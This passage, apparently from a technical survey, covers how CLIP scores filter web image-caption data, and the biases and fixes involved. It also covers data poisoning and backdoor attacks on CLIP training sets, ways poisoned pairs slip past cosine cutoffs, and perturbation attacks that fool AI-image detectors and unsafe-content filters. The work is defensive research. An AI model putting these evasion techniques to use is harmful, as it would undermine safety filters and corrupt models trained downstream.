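Ordinary filters don't select such extreme sets, but milder versions of the test gave similar results. Training on three million random pairs gave an accuracy of 20.4%, compared with 22.8% for pairs without writing in the image and 7.1% for pairs that all had writing. The harm comes mainly from writing that matches the caption. When the writing shared no word with the caption, accuracy was 19.3%, close to that of the random set.

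Whether these pairs are bad data depends on what the model is for. Lin and colleagues also trained BLIP, the image-text model, on some of the same sets. On a captioning test that requires reading, it scored 92.1 after training on images with writing and 41.5 after training on images without. On ordinary photographs, it did better after training on images without writing, scoring 116.2 rather than 108.9. A filter that removes all images with writing would be a poor choice for a model meant to read receipts or road signs.

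The web is full of pictures with writing, so CLIP filtering can't be the only reason that LAION has so many. The team compared LAION-2B with Conceptual 12M, a dataset whose builders filtered it with rules instead of CLIP. In Conceptual 12M, 37% of the images contained writing, and 6% of caption words appeared exactly in the image, compared with 15% in LAION-2B. That suggests the CLIP filter adds to the problem, but the two datasets differ in other ways. Measuring one pool of images before and after CLIP filtering would show the filter's effect more clearly.

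### Remedies for the written-text bias

*T-MARS* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) hides text in images before computing the score. Software finds the areas of each image that contain text, without reading it, and fills them with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. CLIP then compares the masked image with the caption, and the filter drops the half of the pairs with the lowest cosine similarities. Training uses the original images.

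Maini and colleagues built a filter that scores how well each image matches its caption after the writing in the image has been removed. A book cover with nothing but a title then scores badly, but a labelled wine bottle is still recognisable. They sorted 500 LAION pairs by hand and found 103 in which writing was the only link between image and caption. The filter removed 95 of these. It also removed 50 of the 96 images in which both the writing and the picture matched the caption, and 76 of the 234 that matched without any writing. Because the filter always discards half the data, it cannot avoid losing some good pairs.

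On 64 million pairs from LAION, the method raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%. Keeping the half with the highest ordinary CLIP scores instead lowered accuracy to 25.7%. Both filters kept the same number of pairs, so dataset size doesn't explain the difference.

A simpler method, which needs no text detector, is to score the mirror image. Yu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Details*, noticed that OpenAI had trained CLIP without mirrored images, so the model is bad at reading reversed writing but still recognises a reversed dog. The method could stop working with an encoder trained on mirrored images. Yu and colleagues report that the mirror score worked better than the best setting of the ordinary score. Their main results combine it with a matching score from BLIP, so those figures don't isolate its effect.

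The strictest remedy is to discard every image in which software detects writing. Lin and colleagues did this to LAION-2B, then applied a CLIP cutoff of 0.3, a minimum aesthetic score and a check for duplicates, which left 107 million pairs. A CLIP model trained on these pairs reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 66.6% for one trained on all of LAION-2B. The second model had about 20 times as much data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing images with writing. A less strict version discards an image only if its writing overlaps with the caption. This requires reading the text, which Maini and colleagues estimate takes ten times as much computation as masking it.

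In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) replaced OpenAI's CLIP with one they trained as a filter. They started from OpenAI's weights, continued training on 357 million pairs whose captions people had checked, and then fine-tuned the network on three smaller datasets, including ImageNet. The filter still scores pairs by cosine and keeps the top 15%. Nothing in the method targets writing in the images, so any protection against it has to come from the better training data.

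The table compares these filters on DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs. The last column is the average score over DataComp's 38 tests.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 million | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| LAION-2B's rule | 13 million | 23.0% | 29.2% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 38 million | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| DataComp-1B's rule | 14 million | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| No writing that overlaps with the caption | 34 million | 29.4% | 34.3% |
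| T-MARS | 25 million | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| Mirror score with BLIP and basic checks | 54 million | 26.5% | 32.2% |
| The same, with data matched to the tests | 23 million | 31.8% | 36.2% |
| Data filtering network | about 19 million | 37.1% | 37.3% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because when Yu and colleagues trained ten models on identical data, the models' average scores had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points. T-MARS and the full mirror-score method are therefore tied. The seventh row may also understate how well the mirror score works, because the filter in that row kept far more pairs than the others.

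The filtering network leads partly because it was fine-tuned on ImageNet, which pulls its selection towards ImageNet-like images and helps on the ImageNet test. On the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, the network beat DataComp-1B by 2.2 points on ImageNet but by only 0.6 points on average. The checked captions are private, but *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reproduced the method with public data. Its best version reached 34.2% on ImageNet, well above plain CLIP filtering but below the original's 37.1%.

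Captions can mislead the filter too. In *Devil in the Number*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed numbers and bracketed text from captions before scoring them. On DataComp's smallest pool, this had no clear effect on ImageNet accuracy, which went from 5.0% to 4.8% when they kept 30% of the pairs and from 4.5% to 4.6% when they kept 40%.

### Whose images and languages the filter discards

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's cutoff of 0.243 to 12.8 million pairs and compared the share of each group that the filter kept. Overall, it kept 30% of the pairs.

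Pass rates varied widely by language. English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample, and 48% of them passed. If that sample had the overall pass rate of 30%, then only about 20% of the other captions passed, and the English share rose from 35.5% to about 57% after filtering. Among the other languages, Western European ones such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates. OpenAI trained CLIP mainly on English text, so it scores many captions in other languages unreliably, and an accurate caption in Thai may score as low as a meaningless one. DataComp-1B's additional rule then excludes all non-English captions.

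Websites hosted in Western countries also had higher pass rates than others. The gap was smaller for English text alone but sometimes remained, so language explains part of it but perhaps not all.

The team ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 pictures and examined about 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Before filtering, the set had 42.1% more faces labelled male than female. Afterwards it had 63.9% more, because the pass rate for the male group was 3.8 percentage points higher. Among people the software judged to be under 20, though, the female group passed more often than the male group.

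Pictures in the Asian group had the lowest pass rate, followed by the white, Latino and Black groups, according to a method that compares faces using CLIP itself. The results for race were therefore more complicated than a general bias towards white people. White faces made up about two-thirds of the pictures before filtering and remained a majority afterwards.

Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed the filter much less often than captions with other identity words. One possible reason is that a picture seldom shows a person's sexual orientation, so a true caption that mentions it may match the picture poorly. Whatever the reason, a model trained on the filtered data has fewer of these examples to learn from.

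Hong and colleagues caution that face-analysis software makes mistakes, more often for some groups than for others, and can't know how people describe themselves. The pass rates also don't show that CLIP would score a picture differently if only the person's sex or ethnicity changed, because some groups may appear more often on websites with carefully written alt text. The audit does show how filtering changes the make-up of the dataset, which is what affects the next model.

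Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category of website. Their captions are accurate because the sites make money when customers find the right picture. The filter thus favours images that their owners sell, and Hong and colleagues point out that this may matter in copyright disputes.

### Poisoned pairs

Attackers add some bad pairs deliberately. In data poisoning, these pairs teach the model a false association, for example that a certain picture of a dog shows a deer. In a backdoor attack, the false association appears only when an image contains a particular pattern.

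A CLIP cutoff should stop the crudest poisoning attempts. A CLIP model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data will probably give a low score to a photograph of a dog with a caption about a deer. Few measurements show how much protection this gives.

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports the nearest experiment. It trained a CLIP model on a million ordinary pairs and 50 poisoned ones. Without any defence, the attack succeeded for 93.75% of the targeted images. The paper then set a cosine cutoff with full knowledge of which pairs were poisoned, which no real dataset builder has. A cutoff that removed 75% of the poisoned pairs also removed 15.7% of the clean ones, and one that removed 85% also removed 23.3%. The attack still succeeded 58.3% of the time in both cases (the paper's text gives 53.84%). The rates of 93.75% and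 58.3% look like 15 out of 16 and 7 out of 12, so the test probably covered few targets.

Filtering reduced the harm but didn't prevent it, because the roughly 7 to 12 poisoned pairs per million that survived were enough to cause some. The cutoff became useless when more of the data was poisoned. At 1,000 poisoned pairs per million, removing 75% of them meant discarding 98.3% of the clean data.

LAION and DataComp might catch more poisoned pairs than this, because they score pairs with an outside CLIP that hasn't been trained on the poisoned data. The cosines in the experiment came from the model being trained, which had already gone through that data once. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) found that one such pass is enough to make poisoned pairs inseparable from clean ones. Its defence first trains the image and text networks separately, so that they don't learn the false pairings, and only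 then uses cosine similarity to decide which pairs are safe. These experiments don't show how many poisoned pairs would pass LAION's or DataComp's actual cutoff, or how much harm those pairs would do.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TraceGuard* that poisoned pairs can also have natural captions that plausibly fit their images, which leaves little evidence for a filter that checks pairs one at a time. An attacker could also raise a pair's cosine from 0.20 to LAION-2B's cutoff of 0.28 with image perturbations as small as those in Ganz and Elad's test. An adversarially trained encoder, the subject of the next section, would make such perturbations harder to find.

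Even a well-hidden attack has to repeat its false association often enough for the model to learn it. Li and colleagues therefore look for patterns across the whole dataset, checking, for instance, whether pairs with similar images also have similar captions and whether the same phrase recurs with unrelated images. Across 19 attack set-ups, their filter removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned pairs and 5.4% of clean ones. When models were trained on the filtered data, the attacks' success measure was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 set-ups. The filter sometimes failed against attackers who knew how it worked, and it also discarded pairs from datasets that had not been poisoned.

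Losing 5.4% of clean pairs is a small loss for builders who already discard 70% of their pool. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) also compares each pair with its neighbours, and reports near-perfect detection on a dataset of 2.3 million pairs in under 15 minutes. When applied to web data, the method found backdoors that nobody seems to have planted, and popular open models had already learned some of them.

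A filter can't protect against an image that changes after the check. LAION and DataComp distribute lists of web addresses rather than images, so whoever controls an address can later put a different image there. DataComp includes a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file does, so anyone who downloads the data can detect a swap. The hash doesn't detect images that were poisoned before DataComp collected them.

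### When one CLIP selects data for the next

LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to choose its data, and other developers trained new CLIP models on that data. If dataset builders then use these models to filter training data, errors could grow from one generation of models to the next.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of the pairs in a raw pool have writing that matches the caption, and that the filter keeps 45% of these and 25% of the rest. Their share of the filtered data is

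0.30 × 0.45 / (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.25) ≈ 44%.

Suppose a new CLIP trained on this data becomes the next filter. If its bias towards writing is the same as the old model's, the share of kept pairs with matching writing is 44% again, because the filter starts from the same raw pool. The error grows only if the new model's bias is stronger. For example, if it keeps 55% of the pairs with matching writing and 20% of the rest, the share rises to 54%.

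Lin and colleagues found some evidence that this can happen. They showed OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION-2B, plain images of single words and compared each image with the same word as text. The average cosine similarity was 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. But a third model, trained on 1.28 billion pairs from DataComp's pool without CLIP filtering, also scored higher than OpenAI's, at 0.338. The figures are consistent with a feedback loop but don't prove one, because web data can evidently teach a model to read this well without CLIP filtering, and cosines from different models aren't strictly comparable.

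Fang and colleagues tested a range of CLIP models and found that a model's ImageNet accuracy did not predict how well it filtered data. One model filtered as well as OpenAI's models despite having 30% lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues likewise gained nothing from a much stronger CLIP. These results give builders little reason to expect a cycle in which better models choose better data.

The quality of the filter's own training data mattered far more. When Fang and colleagues replaced even a small part of a clean training set with unfiltered web pairs, the filter became much worse, and the data it chose was only slightly better than unfiltered data. A CLIP model trained on billions of loosely filtered pairs may therefore classify images very well but filter training data poorly.

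### Filters in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has moved away from a single CLIP cutoff. In September 2026, Li and colleagues described filters that compare the image with a machine-written caption, check whether individual phrases fit the picture, or combine several quality scores. *Filter Like You Test* learns which pairs to keep based on how much they improve a model on later tasks. One version takes the scores of existing filters as input and works well only when those scores are good, so errors that those filters share could still carry over.

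MetaCLIP, an earlier alternative, selects pairs by keywords in the caption instead of by CLIP score, then balances how often each subject appears. This filter can't favor images that contain the text of their captions, but it also can't detect when an image and its caption are unrelated.

None of this research shows which methods the builders of the leading open datasets of 2025 and 2026 use, and a published method may never be used to build a production dataset. LAION-2B and DataComp-1B remain the best-documented examples of filtering at this scale.

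## Replacing CLIP with an adversarially trained encoder

Adversarial training changes the CLIP encoder itself, whereas SC-Pro and most of the other repairs described so far add checks around it. If a small perturbation can no longer move the embedding far, every filter, detector and metric built on that embedding becomes harder to fool without a separate redesign. CLIP-JEM applied this idea to image-text scores, and other researchers have tried it on detectors and filters.

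### The training objective

The encoder behind most of these tests, RobustCLIP, comes from Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*. They call their training method FARE. It starts from OpenAI's CLIP and fine-tunes a copy of the image network. Write φ₀ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, and φ for the copy. For each training image x, the software searches for the perturbed version z whose embedding φ(z) lies farthest from the original embedding φ₀(x). It then adjusts φ to shrink that distance. The whole objective is to find the φ that minimises

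the sum over all x of [ the maximum of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over all z within ε of x ],

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and ε is the perturbation budget. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's.

The unperturbed image is one of the allowed values of z, so the new encoder is also trained to match the old one on ordinary pictures. Existing probes, thresholds and text embeddings should therefore keep working, at least roughly. FARE needs no labels or captions. Schlarmann and colleagues ran it for two passes over ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. They trained one version with perturbations of up to 2/255 and another with perturbations of up to 4/255.

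An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match perturbed ImageNet pictures to the names of their categories. Nothing in this training keeps the encoder's other embeddings close to their original values. On unperturbed pictures, the average squared distance from the original embedding was 292.7 for TeCoA and 47.6 for FARE, both trained at 4/255.

### From a stable embedding to a stable verdict

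Take a linear probe with the score s(x) = w·φ(x) + b. If an attacker replaces x with z, the constant b cancels and the score changes by

s(z) − s(x) = w·(φ(z) − φ(x)).

The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. If no perturbation within the budget moves the embedding by more than r, then

|s(z) − s(x)| ≤ ‖w‖ × r.

If an image's score exceeds the threshold by more than ‖w‖ × r, no attack within the budget can change its classification, even if the attacker knows w exactly.

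For judges that use cosine similarity, a theorem by Schlarmann and colleagues similarly limits the change in the cosine to 2r/‖φ(x)‖. In a filter like Stable Diffusion's, a change of 0.01 can decide the verdict. Guaranteeing a smaller change is demanding, since r would have to be less than 0.5% of the embedding's length.

The measured values of r are much smaller than for ordinary CLIP, but not tiny. On 500 ImageNet pictures, an attack at 4/255 moved ordinary CLIP's embedding by a typical distance of 30 (the square root of the average squared distance, 903.8). The attacked embedding from the 4/255 version of RobustCLIP was about 9 from the original CLIP embedding. A probe trained on RobustCLIP depends instead on how far the attack moves the embedding from RobustCLIP's own unperturbed embedding. That unperturbed embedding is about 7 from the original CLIP embedding, so the movement could be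 as large as 16 (9 + 7), roughly half of ordinary CLIP's.

Retraining the probe can also change its weight vector w. If the new encoder separates the classes less clearly, the probe may need a longer w to spread their scores apart, which would cancel part of the gain.

Training also doesn't guarantee any particular r. PGD finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst, so the true maximum may be larger than the measured one. The objective is a sum over training images, so it can be low even if the embeddings of a few images still move a long way, and it sets no limit for new images or larger perturbation budgets.

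### Swapping the encoder in UnivFD

Mavali and colleagues replaced the encoder in UnivFD, the linear-probe detector of AI-generated images, with RobustCLIP and retrained the linear layer on the same images. The table compares the original with the two new versions under the diverse-input attack, the strongest of their five, at 8/255. The first four rows give AUROC in percent. The last two give the share of generated images detected at a 5% false positive rate.

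| Test | UnivFD | RobustCLIP, 2/255 | RobustCLIP, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 91.4 | 88.3 | 84.4 |
| Attacked | 0.1 | 60.5 | 72.2 |
| Attacked, medium degradation | 6.0 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Attacked, heavy degradation | 47.9 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| Caught, unperturbed | 65.9 | 62.4 | 54.4 |
| Caught, attacked | 0.0 | 16.9 | 29.7 |

(The running text of the paper gives 68.9 and 75.7 for the two new versions under attack, which doesn't match its own table.)

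Whether the swap is worthwhile depends on how many forgers perturb their images. Let p be the perturbed share of all generated images. The 4/255 version catches more of them overall if

54.4 × (1 − p) + 29.7 × p > 65.9 × (1 − p),

which requires p to be above about 28%. For the 2/255 version the break-even point is about 17%. The estimate is rough, because the tests perturbed real photographs too. A platform that worries mostly about deliberate deception might also switch much sooner, since perturbed fakes are the ones it most wants to catch.

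More seriously, the new encoder may never have been attacked directly. Mavali and colleagues tested the new versions against "the same attacks" as the old one, but they report no perturbations computed on RobustCLIP and don't say whether they repeated the query attack on the new detectors. Their plain PGD results also suggest that they didn't use the new encoder's gradients. Plain PGD cut the original UnivFD to 0.1 but left the 4/255 version at 76.5, doing less damage to that version than the diverse-input attack did. PGD with the new encoder's own gradients would probably have done more.

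RobustCLIP's weights are public, so a forger could run that attack. Schlarmann and colleagues put the 4/255 version into LLaVA, a vision-language model, and scored its captions against human ones. The captions scored 102 on unperturbed pictures and between 105 and 109 on pictures perturbed at 4/255 to fool models with ordinary CLIP. Those attacks had no visible effect, and the slight rise may be due to the smaller sample of perturbed pictures. When the attack targeted LLaVA with the robust encoder, the score fell to 41. The 72.2 in the UnivFD test is therefore best read as an upper limit.

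The UnivFD test also lacks a control in which CLIP is replaced with another encoder that wasn't adversarially trained. Eddoubi and colleagues found that every attack computed on a single detector had a success rate of 7.5% or less on at least one other detector. In their tests, ordinary DINOv2 probes lost 13 to 15% of their AUROC to perturbations computed on other encoders, similar to the 14% lost by the 4/255 version of UnivFD. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks differed and because RobustCLIP is derived from CLIP, so attacks on CLIP should transfer to it more easily than to DINOv2. Adversarial training probably did help, but the test can't separate its effect from that of switching to an encoder the attack wasn't computed on.

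### Direct attacks on filters for unsafe images

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) provides stronger evidence, attacking each encoder with its own gradients. Its filter compares an image with 1,500 labelled pictures, 500 each of harmless, suggestive and pornographic content, and copies the label of the most similar one, without a trained probe. The attacker knows the encoder but not the labelled collection, so the attack pulls the image's embedding towards those of 16 other pictures of the desired class. The perturbation budget was 8/255, twice the budget used to train the robust encoders.

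The table gives the percentage of test images labeled correctly. DreamSim and LipSim are similarity metrics. DreamSim combines three encoders, and LipSim's design limits how fast its output can change as its input changes.

| Encoder | Pornographic | Attacked | Harmless | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 91.6 | 4.2 | 89.4 | 1.0 |
| DreamSim | 95.6 | 5.4 | 88.6 | 0.8 |
| LipSim | 61.6 | 25.8 | 66.4 | 9.6 |
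| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 46.6 |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2 | 75.0 | 88.6 | 50.6 |

Replacing CLIP with FARE barely reduced performance on unperturbed pictures here and kept most of the detection rate under attack. TeCoA did worse on unperturbed pictures, as expected of a method that protects only ImageNet's categories. LipSim has a mathematical guarantee of robustness, though for a different measure of perturbation size. It missed more than a third of the pornographic pictures even without an attack.

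Harmless pictures were less well protected. Attackers trying to make the filter reject someone else's harmless picture still succeeded about a third of the time against FARE, and they moved another 15% of the pictures into the suggestive class.

An attacker with the labelled collection could probably do better. When Croce and colleagues attacked LAION's NSFW detector with access only to its encoder, the detector caught 28.2% of unsafe images. It caught none when the attack also had access to the small classifier on top of the encoder.

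They also combined the two approaches, rejecting an image if either LAION's detector or the FARE-based filter flagged it. For this test they dropped the suggestive class, which makes the task easier. The combination caught 99.8% of unsafe images without an attack and at least 91.0% with one. An image must fool both filters at once to get through, so the combination catches any image that either filter alone would always catch. But the 91.0% relies partly on the 28.2% that LAION's detector still caught when the attacker couldn't see its classifier. Without that result, the calculation supports only the 82.8% that the FARE-based filter caught alone.

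The combination also raised the share of harmless images wrongly rejected from 1.8% to 10.4%. If those rates held across the billions of images in LAION-5B, it would reject nearly 500 million more harmless ones. Croce and colleagues thought this loss acceptable for a training set, which seems right because dataset builders already discard most of what they collect, but a social network could hardly accept it.

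The goal of one dataset-filtering test was to remove pictures of guns from ImageNet by comparing its images with 500 gun pictures and 500 harmless ones from Flickr. Under attack, ordinary CLIP caught 9.9% and the FARE version caught 92.4%. This probably overstates FARE's advantage, because its adversarial training also used ImageNet pictures.

Croce and colleagues checked their attacks more thoroughly than most, though on a different task. They tested whether the encoder agrees with people about which of two pictures looks more like a third. At 4/255, FARE's accuracy was 74.3% after both 50 and 1,000 attack steps. An attack that doesn't use gradients found no further errors, and in a related test of TeCoA, accuracy fell to zero once the budget was large enough. PerspectiveVision's high robustness figures came without such checks.

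On this similarity task, adversarial training even raised accuracy on unperturbed pictures, from 87.2% to 90.6%. Croce and colleagues suspect that the training suppresses fine details that people don't use when they compare pictures.

### What the new encoder costs and what it leaves alone

For most other tasks, accuracy falls. Schlarmann and colleagues measured average accuracy on 13 sets of images that the training had not used:

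| Encoder | Unperturbed | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| FARE at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

The loss of accuracy varies by task. With the 4/255 version, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 87.1% on pet breeds, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite photographs. Other filters may therefore lose more accuracy than the pornography filter did.

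Protection fades quickly when attacks exceed the training budget. A smaller FARE model trained at 1/255 averaged 38.0% accuracy at that budget, 20.1% at 2/255 and 2.9% at 4/255. The filter for pornographic images held up much better at twice its training budget, probably because pornographic and harmless pictures lie far apart in the embedding. Real and generated photographs of the same scene presumably lie much closer together, which is another reason to doubt that the UnivFD result would hold under a direct attack.

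FARE also doesn't correct CLIP's errors on ordinary images. It trains the new encoder to match CLIP's own embeddings of unperturbed images, so the better the training works, the more closely the encoder reproduces those errors. If CLIP places a picture of a politician in swimwear near a forbidden concept, or gives a book cover a high score for containing its own title, the new encoder is trained to do the same. Separate training on better captions or labels might fix such errors.

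Robustness figures also depend on the strength of the attack used to measure them. On a captioning test at 2/255, a model with the 4/255 encoder scored 67.9 under an earlier attack but only 30.4 under the stronger attack that Schlarmann and colleagues designed.

Many newer defences leave CLIP's weights unchanged and process each image when it arrives. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), one of these, assumes an attacker with full access to the frozen encoder, and lists six other defences evaluated under the same assumption. That makes the results comparable, but such an attacker targets the encoder rather than the defence around it. SC-Pro lost most of its benefit for text prompts once attackers accounted for it, so results against an unaware attacker are little evidence of how well a public defence will work.

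### Perturbed text

A judge that compares images with user-written text can also be attacked through the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies FARE's objective to CLIP's text encoder. Its method, LEAF, trains the encoder to keep the embedding of a slightly misspelt sentence close to the original encoder's embedding of the correct sentence. To find a damaging typo with little compute, LEAF tries a space at 50 random positions, keeps the most damaging position, and then tries 50 random characters there.

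Adversarial training raised accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 44.5% to 63.3% when an attacker could change one character. Image classification accuracy fell only slightly as long as the training excluded typos that turn one English word into another. Without that rule, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, presumably because the network learned to treat different words as the same. The training could make CLIPScore or a caption filter less sensitive to typos. It would make no difference to a filter with fixed concept vectors, such as Stable Diffusion's, because that filter embeds no user text.

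### Robust encoders and evaluations in 2026

Work in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy or to make the training attacks more useful. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) found that perturbations computed against a short label may fail when a richer description replaces the label, so an encoder trained on them is less robust. The paper computes them against richer descriptions instead and reports gains on 16 datasets. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a FARE-style and a TeCoA-style copy of CLIP together with a third network, and keeps their embeddings aligned.

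*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) uses CLIP's original training task, matching images to captions, but with perturbed web images. Using the same objective on ImageNet brought no improvement, so the variety of web data seems to matter. One of its models averaged 56.1% accuracy on unperturbed images from 14 datasets, but a strong set of attacks reduced this to 33.6%, even with a very small perturbation budget of 1/255.

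Larger-scale adversarial training looks more promising. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared several encoders inside a multimodal model. On one test without an attack, the best encoder from the AdvXL family scored 72.4, FARE 67.1 and ordinary CLIP 75.5. Under attack at 4/255, AdvXL scored 57.8, FARE 40.9 and CLIP 28.4. Under the harsher of two attacks at 8/255, AdvXL scored 37.6, FARE 19.1 and CLIP 0. AdvXL came close to CLIP on unperturbed images and beat FARE under attack, but it lost about half its score at 8/255.

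For evaluation metrics, it also matters whether a picture with a raised score has changed in the way the score implies. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) perturbed pictures to match the name of a different object, using the gradients of six encoders in turn. They then measured how much evidence of that object an independent image classifier found. For comparison, they also blended pictures half and half with a real photograph of the object, and these blends scored 5.37.

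At 4/255, the evidence was between 0.08 and 0.39 for all six encoders, so the perturbations added almost nothing that the classifier could recognise. At 64/255, where the perturbations are easily visible, it was about 0.8 for ordinary CLIP and 5.24 for TeCoA, almost the level of the blend. Ordinary CLIP had the highest similarity scores after the attack but the least evidence. Larger score gains correlated with more evidence on the robust encoders (0.24 to 0.51), but not on ordinary CLIP.

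Croce and colleagues saw the same contrast when they optimised a grey image to match a text. Ordinary CLIP mainly produced noise, while the robust versions produced recognisable subjects. An image generator trained against a robust encoder might therefore have to draw more of what the prompt describes to score highly, but Croce and colleagues left that experiment to future work.
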